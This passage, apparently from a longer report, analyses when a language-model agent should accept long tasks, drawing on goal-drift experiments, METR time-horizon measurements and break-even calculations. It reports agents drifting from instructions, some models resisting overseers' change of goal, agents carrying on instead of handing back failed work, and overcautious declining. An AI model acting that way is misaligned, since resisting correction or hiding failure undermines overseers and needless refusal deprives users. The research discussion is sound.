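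The agents in these experiments always chose between two clear-cut goals, under more persistent pressure than most real work involves. Menon and colleagues used only ten random settings for each trading test, and the models are no longer the newest. The results show that an agent can behave well alone and badly after taking over from a weaker predecessor, but they don't give a probability to use in the break-even formula for a different task.

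### When a change of aim is what the overseers want

Keeping to one's original aims isn't always good, as the plantation heir shows. In another test, Menon and colleagues had an agent pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed its instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. The standard versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned on. The agents that carried on failed by keeping their original goal when their overseers wanted them to change it. Menon and colleagues worry that agents that resist drift very well may also resist correction.

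Their other simulation also raises the Russian's problem. An agent was instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency room queue. The simulation put pressure on it to see the sickest patients first, partly by having critical patients die while they waited. The drift score was the number of pairs of patients whose order violated the instructions, divided by the maximum possible number. Most of the newer models resisted the pressure, and when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, only Qwen3-235B continued to drift noticeably.

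An agent that began to put the sickest patients first had departed from its instructions, but by most people's moral standards it had corrected a mistake. Menon and colleagues wanted to know whether agents keep to their instructions, and their experiment measures only that. But an agent that expects its aims to change can't assume that the change will make things worse or that it will be a correction. Its overseers are in something like the position of the Russian's wife. If the agent tells them why it has come to object to the instructions and leaves the decision to them, they can accept the objection if the reason is good and reject it otherwise.

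### Forgetting, giving less weight and pursuing something else

An agent that ends up with the wrong portfolio may have lost its instructions, may be following them only in part, or may be pursuing a different goal. Asking the agent what its goal is can often distinguish these cases. Arike and colleagues had each agent state its goal at the end of the hardest trading runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always stated it correctly. GPT-4o mini gave a wrong or mixed goal in a large majority of runs, and in general the models that drifted most also misstated their goals most often. Some later models named the right goal but kept the wrong stocks, which suggests they still had their instructions but followed them only in part.

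Models can perform worse in long conversations even if they lose none of the text and nobody pushes them towards another goal. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, either with complete instructions or in simulated conversations that began with an incomplete request. Performance was an average of 39% lower in the conversations. The models' best work was somewhat worse, but they mainly became much less reliable. Once they had taken a wrong turn, they usually didn't recover.

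Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models keep their abilities but perform worse because of a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. Their method for dealing with this gap significantly reduced the loss in performance. If the gap is the cause, the agent's aims may not have changed. It may have guessed at the start what the user wanted and stuck to that guess. An agent that expects this can often avoid it by asking for the full requirements before it accepts the task.

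The differences matter because the ethical views don't apply to all these failures in the same way. The following table applies those views to agents, but their defenders haven't stated these conclusions. It uses the professor's usual values and assumes that nothing the agent can do now would prevent the failure.

| What goes wrong | Actualists | Possibilists |
|---|---|---|
| The agent loses the instruction | Decline | Decline, if only what it could do intentionally counts |
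| It still has the instruction but gives it less weight | Decline | Accept, and follow the instruction in full |
| It pursues something else | Decline, if the new aim would lead to a worse result | Accept, and keep to the original aim, unless the later agent counts as someone else |

Securitists would agree with actualists in all three rows, given the assumption that nothing the agent can do now would help. But usually something would help. An agent that will lose an instruction needs a reminder. An agent that will remember an instruction but give it too little weight may benefit more from a more explicit one. GPT-5-mini, for example, didn't fully return to the goal in the trading simulation when its instructions left out the stocks it already held, but it did so consistently once the instructions mentioned them. An agent that will pursue something else may disregard both a reminder and a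 clearer instruction, so, like the Russian, it needs a restriction that it can't lift by itself.

These remedies can also conflict. An agent that passes its full record to a successor is less likely to lose something important, but the successor may copy any bad habits in the record. A short summary leaves out most of the old behaviour, along with some of the facts and rules the successor needs. The experiments on inherited drift suggest that an agent that has already drifted may do better to hand over the original instructions and the finished work without the history. Menon and colleagues didn't test this, and a successor without the history might repeat the same mistakes.

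## How should a language-model agent decide whether to take on a long task?

The longer a task is, the more chances an agent has to lose its instructions, drift from them or make an ordinary mistake. Even an agent with little insight into its own abilities may be able to estimate how long a task would take a person. If it also knows how its success rate falls as that time increases, it can use the estimate to decide whether to accept the task.

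### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR timed people with relevant experience on a set of mostly software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of how each agent's success rate fell as the human time rose. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. This horizon was about 110 minutes for o3, a leading model at the time, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

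A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed knew little about each project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

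OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, was about 12 hours. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

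In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next round of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

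An agent that has to be more reliable must limit itself to shorter tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### A constant risk of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the way success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has already got. If h is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

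S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h).

The agent's chance of success halves with each additional horizon of task length, so it is 50% at one horizon, 25% at two and 12.5% at three. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, because the agent has to succeed at both halves. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through one day's work therefore has only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many steps, any of which can ruin the whole. His curve fitted METR's data about as well overall as METR's own, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that an 80% horizon will be about 32% as long as a 50% horizon, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about 25% as long. People don't seem to follow the same curve. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. With a constant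 risk, they would have completed fewer than 1% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord gives 6.25%, but his own squaring rule gives 0.4%.)

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) supports the constant-risk model in most cases. It analysed 10,664 runs and compared several possible shapes for the decline in success. A geometric decline, in which each extra step reduces the chance of success by the same proportion, fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success fell suddenly, with strong models remaining almost perfect up to a critical length. An agent with this pattern should accept almost any task below the critical length and be very wary of longer ones.

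### The longest task worth accepting

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a constant risk of failure, and that, as in the professor's case, finishing is worth 10, declining 6 and botching the task 0.

| Length of task | Chance of success | Value of accepting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 8.4 | Accept |
| 2 hours | 71% | 7.1 | Accept |
| 4 hours | 50% | 5.0 | Decline |
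| 8 hours | 25% | 2.5 | Decline |

The agent should accept as long as its chance of success is above the break-even probability p\*, which is 0.6 here. The longest task worth accepting is therefore

t\* = h × log₂(1/p\*) = 4 × log₂(1/0.6) ≈ 2.9 hours.

With these values, the agent should turn down some tasks that are well within its 50% horizon. If a botched task were worth −40, the break-even probability would be 0.92 and the break-even length only 29 minutes.

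This calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the whole task. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because they don't depend on each other. Suppose instead that a four-hour job consists of four independent one-hour pieces, each worth a quarter of the total. The agent has an 84% chance of completing each piece, so it can expect 8.4 from the job instead of 5, and should accept. Before declining a long job, an agent should find out whether the user could still use part of it.

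### Which horizon applies to the job?

The answer can also depend on which estimate of its time horizon the agent uses. Suppose an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 is offered a ten-hour task. If its horizon is 12 hours, METR's central estimate, the constant-risk model gives it a 56% chance of success, which is just too low to accept. But the chance is 25% at the bottom of METR's confidence interval and 90% at the top. The agent might be right to decline, but the measurement is too imprecise for it to be confident about that.

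Real work may also be harder than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when someone judges the work as a whole. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on everyday tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

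*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further, arguing that internal data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work. It claims that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. The companies' data cover their own projects, so they may not apply elsewhere either, but an agent should rely on a record from similar work over a general benchmark. If our agent's four-hour horizon shrank to one hour on a particular user's projects, the longest task worth accepting would fall from 2.9 hours to 44 minutes.

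### When one mistake leads to another

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make more mistakes as they go on, using a task that requires no planning. Each model had a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

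In the first experiment, models had to answer without reasoning beforehand. Nearly all got the first step right. A model with a constant error rate of 1% per step would have an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without one, and the models became less accurate from one turn to the next.

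Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. A longer context might make any model less accurate, or a model might be copying its own earlier mistakes. They rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the previous answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no mistakes, the largest models were still almost perfect. But the more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the models made, and this happened in larger models too. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. It resembles the habit that may explain drift in the trading experiments.

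Models that reason before answering did much better. Versions of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that such models may aim at success instead of continuing the text because they were trained with rewards, or may work out each turn afresh. For models without reasoning, removing the earlier history helped, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

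If a single mistake ruins a task, self-conditioning doesn't affect an agent's chance of finishing, because an agent that is still on course has no earlier mistakes to copy. Self-conditioning matters when mistakes are repairable, because an agent that has made one is more likely to make another than to recover. The loss of accuracy in longer contexts is a more direct problem for Ord's constant-risk model, since it affects even an agent that has made no mistakes. In these tests, the largest models mostly avoided that loss for up to 100 turns. But adding up numbers is much simpler than most long tasks, so an agent shouldn't assume that it will do as well on them.

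### Does the risk rise or fall?

Ord gave up his own hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve,

S(t) = (1/2)^((t/h)^k),

in which k determines how the risk changes. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls during a task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents were all below 1 and mostly around 0.6, while his estimate for people was about 0.37. Ord concluded that agents probably become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

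Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that METR's curve can't establish this, because it combines easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure in each hour, and the other half carry a 70% risk. An agent would complete 60% of the one-hour tasks, 45% of the two-hour tasks and 38% of the three-hour tasks. The risk would appear to fall from 40% in the first hour to 25% in the second and 16% in the third. This happens because most of the hard tasks fail early and leave mostly easy ones, not because any task becomes safer. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

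Zhao proposes comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the risk of failure is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour version of it. If the risk rises during a task, success at the two-hour version is less likely than two successes at the one-hour task. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggested a rising risk. In the newer data, the evidence of a rising risk for leading models disappeared when he used only tasks that people had been timed on.

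Zhao's results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, for example that repeated runs succeed or fail independently. The same results could also arise without the agent getting worse as it works, if a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs to do it. Zhao thinks only experiments with several lengths of the same task could decide between these explanations.

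For many decisions, the shape of the curve hardly matters. The following table keeps the 50% horizon at four hours and changes only k.

| k | Chance of completing a two-hour task | Longest task worth accepting | The same, if botching is worth −40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 63% | 2.4 hours | 7 minutes |
| 1 | 71% | 2.9 hours | 29 minutes |
| 1.5 | 78% | 3.3 hours | 58 minutes |

The agent should accept the two-hour task and decline the four-hour one in every row. But time horizons are least informative when a botched task would do serious harm, which is when an agent most needs to know its limits. In those cases, the longest task worth accepting varies by a factor of eight. Ord makes a similar point about 99% horizons, which are about a twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's. The data don't show which curve is right.

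### A check after two hours

So far the agent has had to accept the whole task or none of it. Now suppose that after two hours of the four-hour task, someone can reliably check whether the work is on course. If it isn't, the agent can hand the task back. Doing so is worth 5, slightly less than declining at the start, because the user has lost some time.

With a constant risk, there are three possible results:

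- The agent completes both halves (a 50% chance, worth 10).
- It completes the first half but fails in the second (21%, worth 0).
- It fails in the first half and hands the task back (29%, worth 5).

Accepting is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.29 × 5, or about 6.5, compared with 5 without the check. The agent should therefore accept a task it previously should have declined. The halfway check also raises the longest task worth accepting from 2.9 hours to about 4.9. It makes some failures much less harmful, though it doesn't make the agent more likely to finish the four-hour task.

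Accepting is better than declining only if the check comes at least 77 minutes into the task. The agent has only a 16% chance of failing in the first hour, so a check at one hour would raise the value of accepting to just 5.8, which is still less than the value of declining. A later check would catch more failures, but the user would also have waited longer, so handing the task back might be worth less than 5.

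Here, whether the risk rises or falls during a task matters even if the overall chance of success stays at 50%. Suppose the first two hours carry the same risk as a separate two-hour task. Accepting with the check is worth 6.8 when k is 0.6, because the risk falls over time and many failures happen before the check. It is worth only 6.1 when k is 1.5, because the risk rises and most failures happen after the check.

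Few checks are perfectly reliable. A check might pass a failed start, and the agent then carries on for nothing, or it might fail a good one, and the agent hands back work it would probably have finished. If a good start is also worth 5 when the agent hands it back, the two mistakes are equally bad in this example, and the agent should accept the task only if the two error rates add up to less than about 32%. Automatic tests might meet this standard for software, but the agent's own opinion often wouldn't, because models judge their progress poorly.

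### Would the agent hand it back?

The check helps only if the agent stops when the check fails. The agent might instead keep attempting repairs and never return the task. Defenders of the ethical views haven't discussed this case, but their definitions can be applied to it. In the table, the agent can't prevent its mistakes, but it can choose whether to hand back a failed start.

| View | It would hand back a failed start | It could hand it back but would carry on |
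|---|---|---|
| Actualists | Accept (6.5) | Decline (6) |
| Possibilists | Accept (6.5) | Accept, and hand back a failed start (6.5) |
| Securitists | Accept (6.5), if it can settle this now | Accept if something it can do now would make it stop, and otherwise decline |

Actualists treat the agent's persistence as one more way for the task to go wrong. If the agent would carry on after every failed start, accepting is worth 5, the same as if there were no check. It should accept if it would hand the task back after a failed start more than about 68% of the time.

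Possibilists who count only what an agent can intentionally do can treat its mistakes as outside its control, like the storms that cut off a professor's power. They can therefore agree that a four-hour task is too risky without a check. But the agent can hand back a failed start, so when they work out the best course of action, they assume that it will. If the agent could also avoid its mistakes by taking more care, they would value accepting at 10 and tell it to accept with or without a check.

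For securitists, the agent needs a way to ensure now that it will stop later if the check fails. An intention might be enough for a short task, but over two hours the agent might lose it in a summary or give it too little weight. It is safer to have the software end the run automatically when the check fails. This is a precommitment, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, and actualists would recommend it too. Hybridists can give the same practical advice and still hold that the agent has a moral duty to stop without being forced to.

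### Doubts before and during a task

In this example, an agent with doubts does best to raise them before it starts. Declining at that point is worth 6, while handing the task back after two hours is worth 5. If the agent abandons the work without telling anyone, the result may be worth 0, like the review the professor never writes.

But once an agent has started, it should continue at a lower chance of finishing than it needed to accept the task. At the beginning, it needed a 60% chance because the alternative was worth 6. After two hours, that alternative is gone, and the best one left is to hand the task back, which is worth 5. The agent should therefore carry on if its chance of finishing from there is above 50%. If it kept the 60% threshold, it would wrongly give up when its chance was between 50% and 60%.

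Developers can write instructions about when a model should decline or stop, but they can't assume that it will follow them. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends its Claude models to have and plays a crucial role in training them, but Anthropic acknowledges in the preface that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect these ideals. A possibilist could plan as if the model will follow such instructions whenever it can. An actualist would want to see how often it follows them in long runs, because the check makes the four-hour task worth accepting only if the agent usually obeys the instruction to stop.

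### The cost of declining too often

An agent can't fail at a task it declines, so its caution can look better than it is. If our agent accepted only tasks it had at least an 80% chance of completing, it would turn down everything longer than about 77 minutes, including two-hour tasks that are worth 7.1 to accept and 6 to decline. It would lose an average of 1.1 on each of these, and its users might never find out, because they wouldn't see the work it would have done.

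In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, a model that declined every contract would have earned no more than one that accepted them all, so a model had to be selective to make a profit. Length alone is a poor basis for deciding which tasks to accept. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks hardly become more difficult for AI systems as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is therefore much easier for these systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An agent that turned down a 25-minute task only because it was much longer than its usual 5-minute ones would probably be too cautious.

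An agent's reliability also varies greatly among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person 1.5 to 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed third. With the professor's values, accepting every task would then average 5, and declining every task would average 6. If the agent could recognise the tasks it always completes and accept only those, it would average (10 + 6 + 6)/3, or about 7.3.

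This gives the agent a reason to ask the user for help before it decides. The user may know that the agent has completed similar jobs before, or that every agent so far has failed on a particular system. If the answer would reliably identify the tasks the agent can do, asking is worthwhile as long as the loss from asking is less than about 1.3, the difference in value between sorting the tasks correctly and declining them all. The loss from a quick question would usually be much smaller than that, but asking about every small task could soon take more of the user's time than the agent saves.
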